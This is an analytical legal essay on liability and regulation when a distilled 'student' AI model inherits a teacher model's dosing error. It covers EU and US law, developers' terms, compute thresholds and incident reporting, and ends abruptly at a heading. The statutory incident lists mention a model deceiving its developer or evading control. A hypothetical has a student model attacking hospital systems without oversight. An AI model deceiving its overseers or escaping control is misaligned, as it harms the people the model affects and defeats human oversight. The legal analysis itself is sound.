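If Birch is outside the European Union, it remains liable, and the patient can also sue certain businesses inside the Union:

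- **The importer.** This is whoever first supplies the foreign product on the EU market, such as a German software company that resells Birch's student to clinics.
- **Birch's authorised representative.** Birch must have appointed this person or company in writing to carry out specified tasks for it.
- **A fulfilment service provider.** This applies only if there is no importer or representative. The provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, so the rule is of little use for a model that clinics reach online.
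- **A distributor.** It is liable if the patient can't identify any of the businesses above in the Union and the distributor fails, within a month of being asked, to name one or to name its own supplier. A similar rule covers some online marketplaces that sell to consumers.

These rules work less well if the clinic opened an account on Birch's American website. In that case Birch supplied the student itself, so there may be no separate importer or distributor. The clinic probably isn't an importer either, since it used the student but didn't supply it to anyone. Unless Birch has a representative in the Union, the patient may have nobody there to sue under the Directive.

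### What the developers' terms say

Alder and Birch may have agreed in advance who bears such a loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions for customising OpenAI's own models and for classifiers and similar tools that the customer keeps to itself. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", without its approval. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a similar ban in Google's May 2024 terms for developers using its Gemini models.

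All three bans depend on what counts as competing. Birch could argue that a tool for drafting medication instructions doesn't compete with a general chatbot. That argument would be hard to defend against OpenAI, which sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare.

The terms also leave customers with most of the risk of wrong answers. OpenAI provides its services "as is", doesn't promise accurate content, and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs and requires them to tell their users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

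An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI will cover customers of its API against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, though not if they modified the output or combined it with another company's product. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists intellectual property indemnities in Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, and Google has offered them to some cloud customers since 2023. An intellectual property indemnity wouldn't cover Birch against an injured patient's claim.

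OpenAI's customers promise much more in return. They must cover third-party claims related to their own applications, to the outputs they receive or to any use that breaches the agreement. Suppose Birch signed the same agreement with Alder and paid $8,000 for its 800 million tokens. If the patient collected $200,000 from Alder, Birch would have to repay that and Alder's legal costs, because the agreement's cap on damages doesn't apply to indemnities. But if Birch sued Alder over the wrong answers, it could recover no more than it had paid in the previous twelve months, at most $8,000, unless Alder had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. ConductAtlas reports that the January 2026 version of the agreement keeps the twelve-month cap.

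Birch's indemnity may be worth less to Alder than it looks. Many US courts don't let a company use a general indemnity to pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the contract clearly says so. The indemnity is also nearly worthless if Birch is bankrupt.

A negotiated contract can divide the risk differently. Alder might charge more for the dose answers and guarantee that pharmacists had checked them. The clinic could also ask Birch for a guarantee about the student's origins. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* offers a sample clause in which a developer guarantees that it didn't breach anyone's terms in making its model, and indemnifies the customer if that is false. As the article acknowledges, the clause is of little use if the developer has no money or doesn't know where its data came from.

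### Open-weight licences

Developers that publish their models' weights have moved toward allowing distillation. The table lists the licence terms described by Henderson and Lemley and by Legal Layer, along with DeepSeek's.

| Teacher model | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2 | Forbidden, except to improve Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Allowed if the student's name begins with "Llama" |
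| Google's Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Allowed, but Google's terms then cover the student |
| Gemma 4 | Allowed under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| DeepSeek's R1 | Allowed |

Permission to distil doesn't include a promise about quality. The Apache licence, for instance, disclaims warranties and most liability. If Alder had released its model under that licence, Birch would owe Alder no indemnity, but would have little chance of recovering its losses from Alder under the contract. Meta's naming rule also helps investigators, because a developer that follows it publicly identifies the teacher model.

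### Why the terms don't bind the patient

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The patient never accepted Alder's terms, so Alder can't use its disclaimer or damages cap against the patient's claim. The EU Directive also prevents Alder from relying on them. Birch's promise to indemnify Alder affects who bears the cost afterwards, but doesn't change what the patient can collect from Alder.

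The terms can still be useful as evidence. If Alder had told Birch not to use its answers for treatment, a jury might well give Alder a smaller share of the responsibility.

The same principle makes it hard for Alder to control what happens to its outputs. Henderson and Lemley point out that if a user posts a model's outputs online, a competitor that trains on them has never agreed to any restriction. A developer that never dealt with Google would therefore have a good argument that the older Gemma terms don't bind it. Legal Layer reads those terms more broadly, saying that they apply instantly to any student trained to imitate Gemma, even if its developer got the outputs from someone else's public dataset.

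### Alder's own claims against Birch

If Birch trained its student without permission, Alder may have its own claims against Birch, and could deduct any damages from the contribution it owes. Suppose Birch pays the patient the full $1 million and asks Alder for its $200,000 share. If Alder has won $150,000 from Birch for breach of contract, Alder might have to pay only $50,000.

#### Breach of contract

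If Birch opened an account in its own name, the obvious claim is breach of contract. Most US courts hold users to online terms that a website displays clearly enough. But according to Henderson and Lemley, no AI developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms by December 2024, although some had suspended accounts.

One obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect much the same rights. X, formerly Twitter, sued the data company Bright Data for scraping its site. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because the only damage X alleged came from the copying and sale of data. Other courts have enforced contracts that restrict copying, as in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, so the result may depend on where Alder sues. Terms against false accounts and shared passwords are less likely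 to be preempted because they concern access rather than copying.

When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal court disagreed, at least for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case, and sent it back to state court. Variant notes that this history would make it awkward for Anthropic to argue that its own terms are not preempted.

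A ban on competing models may also conflict with antitrust law, since a company can't always make customers promise not to compete, even if it could lawfully refuse to serve them. Even if Alder wins, its remedy is uncertain. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, consider it an open question whether a court would award lost profits or order a company to stop using the student.

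#### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but lets people study a product they obtained fairly to work out how it was made. Legal Layer argues that a company loses this freedom if it knowingly breaks a term against distillation. The best precedent for Alder is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect millions of free insurance quotes and rebuild the database behind them. The court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

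The comparison is imperfect, as Legal Layer acknowledges. The scraper in *Compulife* was copying a database record by record, while Birch's student only learned to imitate how Alder's model answers. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim like this is very unlikely to succeed because ordinary outputs aren't secret. He wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract such reasoning. A trade-secret claim looks more plausible there than in a case like Birch's, which involves only ordinary answers.

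Rutgers describes a lawsuit filed in February 2025 that raised several of these questions. OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical of using manipulative prompts to extract trade secrets from its AI model and build a competing system. It also alleged breach of contract and unauthorised computer access.

#### Copyright and computer access

Copyright is probably Alder's weakest claim. US law requires a human author, so model-written text generally has no copyright unless a person contributed enough to it. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign to customers whatever rights they have in outputs, which would make it difficult to sue a customer for copying those outputs. Alder couldn't rely on copyright in its weights or code either, because Birch never copied them.

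The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more useful against the reseller, who kept returning under false names after Alder closed the accounts. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public website to get protected records. In a civil case, Alder would have to show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intrusion counts. Alder would also have to connect Birch to the reseller's conduct. If Birch had only downloaded the exchanges in a free dataset, none of these claims would be strong.

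Europe has similar gaps. According to Legal Layer, EU law also permits people to study a product and work out its secrets, but allows contracts to forbid this.

### Whether a breach should reduce Alder's share

Suppose a jury would have given Alder 20% of the responsibility if it had sold the answers to Birch. Because the reseller used false accounts, Alder may owe the patient nothing. But if a court holds Alder liable, Alder will ask for a smaller share, perhaps 5%, with Birch's rising to 85%.

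The deception is a good reason to agree if it took away Alder's chance to prevent the injury. Had Birch applied openly, Alder might have asked what the student was for and warned Birch about methotrexate. But the breach alone is a poor reason. A ban on training competing models protects Alder's business, not patients, and the answers would have been just as wrong if Birch had paid for a licence. If every breach reduced a teacher developer's share, developers could limit their liability by writing a ban into their terms and never enforcing it.

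Reducing Alder's share could also hurt the patient instead of Birch. If Birch is bankrupt and the state has several-only liability, cutting Alder's share from 20% to 5% reduces the patient's recovery from $300,000 to $150,000. Birch pays nothing either way, so the patient bears the whole cost of Birch's deception. With joint and several liability, the patient still gets $1 million, and the cut affects only how the defendants divide that amount.

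It would be fairer to leave the breach out of the patient's claim, except where it bears on how careful Alder was, and to settle its other consequences between the developers. Alder could then pay the patient $200,000 and try to recover it from Birch through an indemnity or damages for breach. If Birch had already paid the patient, its fraud wouldn't necessarily stop it from claiming contribution from Alder. Many states deny contribution to someone who intentionally caused the injury, but Birch deceived Alder to get training data, not to hurt a patient.

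## Deciding which safety rules apply to the student model

The patient's claims require an injury, but safety rules apply before one occurs. They determine what a developer must document, test and report, and a regulator can fine the developer for breaking them even if the model never hurts anyone. Several of these rules depend on how much computation went into training. They fit distillation poorly because a student model can gain much of a large model's ability with far less computation.

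### The two thresholds in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most advanced, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

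Both sets of duties depend partly on training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Birch trained its base model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50 times the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models and half the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Its student is therefore probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose, however much computation was used to train it. But Birch's student also learned from web text and from 394,000 exchanges on other subjects, so it can probably do much besides drafting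 medication instructions.

As the provider, Birch has to write the documentation and publish the summary. None of the listed duties would require it to test the student model on doses. Alder has no provider's duties for the student model, because it neither developed the model nor had anyone else develop it.

The guidelines don't apply to liability law, and they aren't binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers three weeks after that date.

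The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have been replaced in July 2026, since their download page still offered the 2025 text in late August 2026. There is some confusion about which version is current because Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the publication date as July 18, 2026 and, further down, as April 28, 2026. The first date is probably a typo for July 18, 2025, when the Commission published the original.

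### What counts as training compute

An annex to the guidelines explains which computation a provider has to count. For the 10²³ threshold, only computation that directly adjusts the model's weights counts. For the 10²⁵ threshold, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities counts, with some exceptions.

Paragraph 120 of the annex deals with synthetic data, meaning text or other data that a model generated. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including computation for data it threw away. For example, if Birch collected 100 answers and trained on the best ten, it would have to count the computation used to generate all 100.

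Paragraph 122 lists what a provider can leave out, including "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". A parent model is more often called a teacher. Birch therefore counts the compute that Alder's model used to answer its 400,000 questions, but not the compute used to train Alder's model. The table assumes that Alder's model uses 200 billion weights for each token.

| Computation | Amount (FLOP) | Counts toward 10²³ | Counts toward 10²⁵ |
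|---|---|---|---|
| Training Birch's base model | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Training it on the exchanges | 10²¹ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the exchanges, if they aren't public | about 3 × 10²⁰ | No | Yes |
| Training Alder's model | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |

Which rules apply depends on whether the last row, Alder's training, counts toward the student's total. If it did, the total would be about 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold for systemic risk.

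The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), says that distilled or quantised versions of a model "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". This is right for quantised versions, which store the original weights less precisely, because the annex counts the training of any existing weights that go into a model. The claim about distilled versions is hard to reconcile with paragraph 122. The firm may have been thinking of a developer that distils its own model, since the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. Birch and Alder are separate companies, so Birch can rely on the annex.

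The annex doesn't explain why it leaves out the teacher's training. One good reason is that an outsider like Birch usually can't find out how much computation that training took. But paragraph 120 has the same problem. Providers are supposed to estimate their totals to within 30%, but Birch doesn't know how many weights Alder's model uses per token, or how much hidden reasoning it wrote before each answer.

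How Birch obtained the exchanges also matters a little. If it downloaded them in a free dataset, it can leave out the computation used to generate them, because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. If it bought them or collected them through false accounts, it has to count that computation. If Alder's model only scored answers written by Birch's own model, the computation used for scoring would probably count under the general rule, although the computation used to train a scoring model wouldn't.

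### A larger campaign

Birch's 400,000 exchanges are few by recent standards, so it is worth checking whether a much larger campaign would reach the thresholds. An illustrative campaign might have 16 million exchanges, about the total that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs in February 2026. If each exchange has 5,000 tokens, the campaign produces 80 billion tokens. The illustration also assumes that the teacher has 200 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and that the student has 30 billion weights.

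Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token:

2 × 200 billion × 80 billion = 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

Training takes about six, because it also has to work out how to adjust each weight:

6 × 30 billion × 80 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

Training the student takes 14% of the compute needed to reach the 10²³ FLOP threshold, and generating the teacher's outputs doesn't count toward it. Together, training and generation use 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.5% of 10²⁵. At the same compute per exchange, a developer would need about 3.4 billion exchanges to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July would use only about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

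The student would have counted as general-purpose under the Commission's first proposal. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the draft threshold was 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final one. The Commission based the lower figure partly on small research models from universities and non-profit groups, but later decided these models were unrepresentative.

In practice, a developer would start from a base model rather than train a 30-billion-weight model from scratch on only 80 billion tokens. If the base model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that training took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 125 times as much as the distillation. The base model therefore almost entirely determines whether the student is a general-purpose model, and whether the student's developer has a provider's duties depends on who made the base model.

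### Students built on another company's base model

Birch made its own base model, but many developers of student models start from weights that someone else published. A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

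In the illustration, the threshold is a third of the base model's compute, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on the 16 million exchanges uses about 2% of that, so the student developer would not normally become a provider. It would need about 670 million exchanges to reach the threshold. The developer of the base model keeps its own duties, but these don't extend to what someone else later trains the model to do.

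The result can change if the developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the base model took, perhaps because its maker never disclosed the number of training tokens. The limit is then a third of the relevant fixed threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for a base model without systemic risk. One pass over the exchanges stays below this limit, but three passes, as in Birch's training, take 4.3 × 10²² FLOP and exceed it. A developer that knew how much computation the base model took could do the same training without becoming a provider.

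If the modifier becomes a provider, its duties cover only the modification. For example, it would have to document the new training data, but not the data used to train the original model. That record could still be useful to an investigator, because the teacher's outputs would be in the new data.

DLA Piper doubts that a third of the original computation is the right guide. The firm has seen institutions quickly change what published models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, with far less computation than that. Anthropic's experiments with distilled models suggest the same. A regulator could act on such evidence because the actual test is whether the change is significant. But a company that calculates that it used only 2% of the limit is unlikely to come forward voluntarily.

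If Alder had published its weights and Birch had trained those instead, Birch would not become the provider, because its 10²¹ FLOP is far below a third of Alder's compute (about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Alder would still have systemic-risk duties for the original model. When Birch uses only Alder's outputs, Alder's duties do not extend to the student, and Birch's duties are mostly documentation. Even if the student is nearly as capable as the teacher, nobody has to assess its systemic risk unless it meets the Act's separate capability test.

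### Classification by capability

Exceeding the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A student model that has such capabilities is legally classed as posing systemic risk, however little computation its training took. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

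When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it considers criteria including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. If Birch sold its student model to 10,000 European clinics, that would support designation but wouldn't be enough by itself.

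Birch couldn't avoid classification by showing that it had good safeguards, because the Commission considers safeguards a way to manage systemic risk, not evidence that a model doesn't have it.

Designation by the Commission is harder to enforce than the compute threshold. A developer that expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training has finished. Under the 2025 guidelines, a high benchmark score doesn't trigger this notice, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to find the student model itself. If the Commission designates the model, the duties begin when it informs the developer, which may be long after clinics have started using the model.

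### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The American laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York amended its law in March 2026 and took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

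Under both laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model. Both groups must report certain serious incidents.

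Alder's model, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a frontier model. Birch's student used about a twentieth of the threshold amount of computation. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Unlike the EU's annex, the text doesn't mention the computation used to generate training data, and no provision adds a teacher's training to a student's total.

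If Birch had fine-tuned Alder's released weights, the computing power used in the original training run would arguably count toward the threshold, and the result could be a frontier model. Birch would probably still not be a frontier developer, because a developer qualifies only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

Neither law addresses an injury like this patient's. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Even Alder, whose model is well above the threshold, would have no duty under these laws to look for a mistake about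 methotrexate.

### The distillation clause that New York removed

New York's law originally had a rule for student models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in December 2025. In that version, a frontier model was either of the following:

1. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
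2. A model produced by distilling such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Alder's model would have met the first definition. At the chip rental prices assumed for the control student, its training cost about $420 million.

Birch's position is less clear because the law's $5 million minimum applied to the cost of "the final training run". If that meant only the training on Alder's answers, the cost was about $2,100. If it included the base model, the cost was about $10 million and the student might have been covered. Counting only the distillation would exclude almost any student, since even training on the 16 million exchanges in the illustration costs about $30,000.

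The definition of distillation was also open to dispute. It covered any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Birch could have argued that its student was much weaker than Alder's model outside medicine. A developer that used a teacher only to score its student's answers could have argued that this was reinforcement learning, not supervised learning.

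The clause probably wouldn't have given Birch any duties anyway. The duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and Birch is worth $20 million. A company could have passed the $100 million threshold with 20 distilled models costing a little over $5 million each. Otherwise, the clause mattered mainly for companies that were already training very large models, including those that distilled their own.

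On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed the amendments, which removed the clause. Her published objection to the original bill was broader. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she criticized broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote her saying that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications". Neither passage mentions distillation.

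The distillation clause most likely disappeared when New York adopted California's text. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, which has no such clause. Powerful AI developers had obtained significant changes to SB 53 before it became law, but this doesn't show that anyone lobbied against the distillation clause in particular. Hochul's complaint about specificity fits the clause quite well, since phrases such as "similar or equivalent capabilities" are open to dispute, but the legislature could have clarified the clause instead of deleting it.

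New York could restore some version of the clause. From 2028, the state office that administers the law must publish an annual report that includes any updates to the law it recommends.

### Choosing between compute, capability and company size

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate before training whether the rules will apply, rather than having to build a dangerous model to find out. Compute is also fairly easy to measure and leaves less room for argument than a test of ability. But the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

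Compute would become a worse proxy for ability if better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust its thresholds to keep up with such advances. Suppose Alder's next model is better than its current one but takes only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It would not be a frontier model under the California and New York definitions, even if it were among the most capable in the world. New York's deleted clause would not have covered a student distilled from it either, because the clause required a teacher trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

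Lawmakers could cover Birch by lowering the threshold a long way, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also cover a 30-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens, whether or not it had learned anything dangerous. Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would be even less precise, because a small model that a hobbyist trained on 1,000 of Alder's answers would then count as having used more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's exclusion is therefore a sensible way to count computation, even though it leaves out most of the computation behind the student's abilities.

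A capability test is better suited to distillation because it measures what the student learned. It also covers students that acquire the teacher's dangerous skills but not its safeguards. But nobody can apply the test until the student exists, and the result depends on how well the examiners test it. A developer can also argue about which benchmarks matter, as Birch might if its student did well in medicine and badly elsewhere.

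The EU's version has a further weakness, because the Commission judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models at the time rather than a fixed level. A student that copied a year-old teacher might help an extortionist write effective malware and still be well behind the newest models. For this kind of misuse, it would make more sense to test whether the student can do a specified dangerous task than to compare it with the leading models.

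Company size is the easiest trigger to check, and using it spares small businesses expensive paperwork. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that New York's $500 million revenue test matches California's. However, revenue is a poor measure of risk from student models because distillation is cheap. If Alder charged $10 per million tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the illustration would cost $800,000, plus $30,000 for training on them. A company with no revenue could raise that from investors. It seems reasonable to let revenue decide how much a developer must publish, but not whether it has to test a model for dangerous abilities.

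For student models, a training-compute threshold works best as an early warning, combined with a capability test for models below it. Regulators need both because a developer that stays well below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to tell them that its student model has become unusually capable.

Even a good capability test would probably miss the methotrexate error, because a model doesn't have to be advanced to write "day" instead of "week". The danger comes from using the model in a clinic. The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses, and Mayer Brown notes that the full set applies directly to AI in products such as medical devices. These rules are much more relevant to the methotrexate error, since they require providers to manage risks, arrange human oversight and use training data that is as free of errors as possible.

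It is uncertain whether a tool that drafts instructions from a doctor's prescription is a medical device, and the answer would depend heavily on how Birch describes the product. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful, without excluding high-risk uses, must also follow the high-risk rules. But a recent amendment to the Act delayed these rules until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, the AI Act gives Birch little reason to check the 6,000 dose answers, though existing medical-device law and the prospect of a lawsuit may give it more.

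## Reporting an incident and recording its origin

After the overdose, someone may have to report it to the authorities. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union put this duty mainly on developers of the largest models. Birch's student model is below the thresholds in those laws, so Birch probably has nothing to report under them. Alder's model is above the thresholds, but the clinic never used it.

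### Who has to report an incident

In California, the developer of a frontier model has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Cooley notes that in both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable agency within 24 hours.

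Three days is rarely enough to find out whose outputs a model learned from. New York lets a developer amend its report later but doesn't require it to, so a developer that guessed wrongly about the source may never correct the record.

Both laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
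- A catastrophic risk, such as an attack that seriously injures more than 50 people, becomes real.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The overdose is none of these. Suppose Birch's student model, running without human oversight, attacks a hospital's computers and seriously injures 60 patients. The harm is large enough, but Birch isn't a frontier developer, and in New York Alder has to report only an incident "involving one of its frontier models". A regulator could argue that Alder's model was involved because it taught the student. That argument is difficult to make because the definition of catastrophic risk requires the frontier model itself to give the dangerous help, commit the crime or escape control. Probably neither company would have to report the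 attack.

If a thief had stolen Alder's weights and used them in the same attack, Alder would have had to report the incident. The laws list the theft of weights as a reportable incident, but not the copying of a model through its outputs.

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering Alder. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. Serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident, and the Commission reads the duty as covering harm that a model causes directly or indirectly. A voluntary code of practice gives providers 15 days to report a serious injury, 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

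If Alder's own model had written the draft and the nurse had followed it, the harm would plainly be indirect. Whether "indirect" also covers harm that passes through another company's model is unsettled. Alder would say that the incident involved Birch's model, not its own. The AI Office could reply that Alder's 40 wrong answers still led to the injury, with one more step in between. That reply is persuasive if an examiner has used a control student to show that the error came from those answers. Accepting a mere resemblance as enough would go too far, because Alder would then have to investigate every injury involving a model that writes like its own. On the wider reading, Alder would be the only company with a duty under these rules, even though the clinic never used its model.

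Birch may still have to report under older laws. If its drafting tool counts as a medical device, EU rules generally give the manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if a patient dies or their health seriously and unexpectedly declines. US rules generally give it 30 days.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does the teacher developer have to report harm by a student? |
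|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Probably not |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developer, to the new state office | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | Unsettled |
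| EU medical-device rules | Manufacturer, to a national authority | Generally 15 days, or 10 for the gravest harm | Probably not |

In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law gives injured people no right to sue over the failure to report.

### What reports and databases record

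Even a developer that reports on time doesn't normally have to say which models its own model learned from. California's law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's office can include only "anonymized and aggregated" information in its annual report, so readers couldn't tell whether two incidents involved models that had learned from the same model. The office can require more information by regulation, which could include the models that a developer's model learned from.

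The EU's code of practice calls for more detail, including the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. A provider could mention a teacher model under any of these headings, although none of them calls for it.

Public databases cover many more incidents because they draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database, the best known, records who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Newer entries often name the system too. The AIAAIC Repository also has columns for the system, developer and deployer. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news, and in February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with sections on the model and its data. None of these formats is known to have a separate field for lineage.

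An entry for the overdose would therefore name Birch as developer and the clinic as deployer. An editor who suspected Alder's answers could say so in the description, but a search for incidents with Alder as developer would miss the entry. The editor could list Alder as a second developer, but the entry would then look as though the two companies had built the model together.

The AI Incident Database files an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the two have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. The last condition rules out most inherited faults, because a model that another company trained on the first model's outputs is a different system, even if it makes the same mistake for the same reason.

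### A procedure for investigators

An investigator can record where a fault came from without waiting for the databases to change. Starting from the clinic's draft, there are five steps:

1. Preserve the exact model version. Birch may update the student within days, perhaps to correct this very error. The investigator should ask Birch to keep the weights that the clinic was using, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the log of the request. They should also record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
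2. List every layer: the clinic's drafting application, Birch's student, its base model and Alder's model. The list should include any reseller or dataset in between. If the investigator doesn't know what a layer was, the record should say "unknown" and not skip it.
3. State a confidence for each link, and the evidence for it. A training file and a similar writing style may both point to Alder, but they don't deserve the same confidence.
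4. Notify the teacher developer. The notice should give the request, the wrong answer and the likely version of Alder's model, but not the patient's details. It should also ask Alder to keep that version and its logs.
5. Check other students of the same teacher for the same fault.

The third step matters because doubts multiply along a chain. Suppose the investigator is 99% sure that Birch's student wrote the draft. Given that, they are 95% sure that the student trained on Alder's answers, and given both, 80% sure that those answers caused the error. The chance that the whole chain holds is

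0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 75%

The separate figures are more useful than the total because they show that most of the doubt is about causation. The next $21,000 should therefore go to control students rather than another watermark test. A chain can also be weaker than it looks, since three links at 70% each have only a 34% chance of all holding.

Alder should hear about the error early, even at 34%, because other patients may be taking the wrong dose. Notifying Alder isn't an accusation, but it does have legal consequences, since Alder can no longer claim it had no reason to check its own model or warn its customers.

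For the last step, suppose Alder has licensed its answers to three other companies, which trained their models on them. The investigator sends the clinic's request 300 times each to Alder's model, the three licensed students and five medical models trained on other models' outputs. Alder's model writes "once a day" in 8% of its drafts. Two of the licensed students do so in 6% and 11%, while the third and the five unrelated models never do. This pattern is evidence that the fault was inherited. The third student is only weak evidence against this, because its developer may have filtered out the wrong doses. If the unrelated models had made the mistake about as often as Alder's, a widely copied web page would be a more likely source.

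A model that makes no errors in 300 test drafts could still have an error rate of about 1%. The investigator can use Alder's contracts to find licensed student models, but may never find those whose developers used false accounts.

### The South Korean bank breaches

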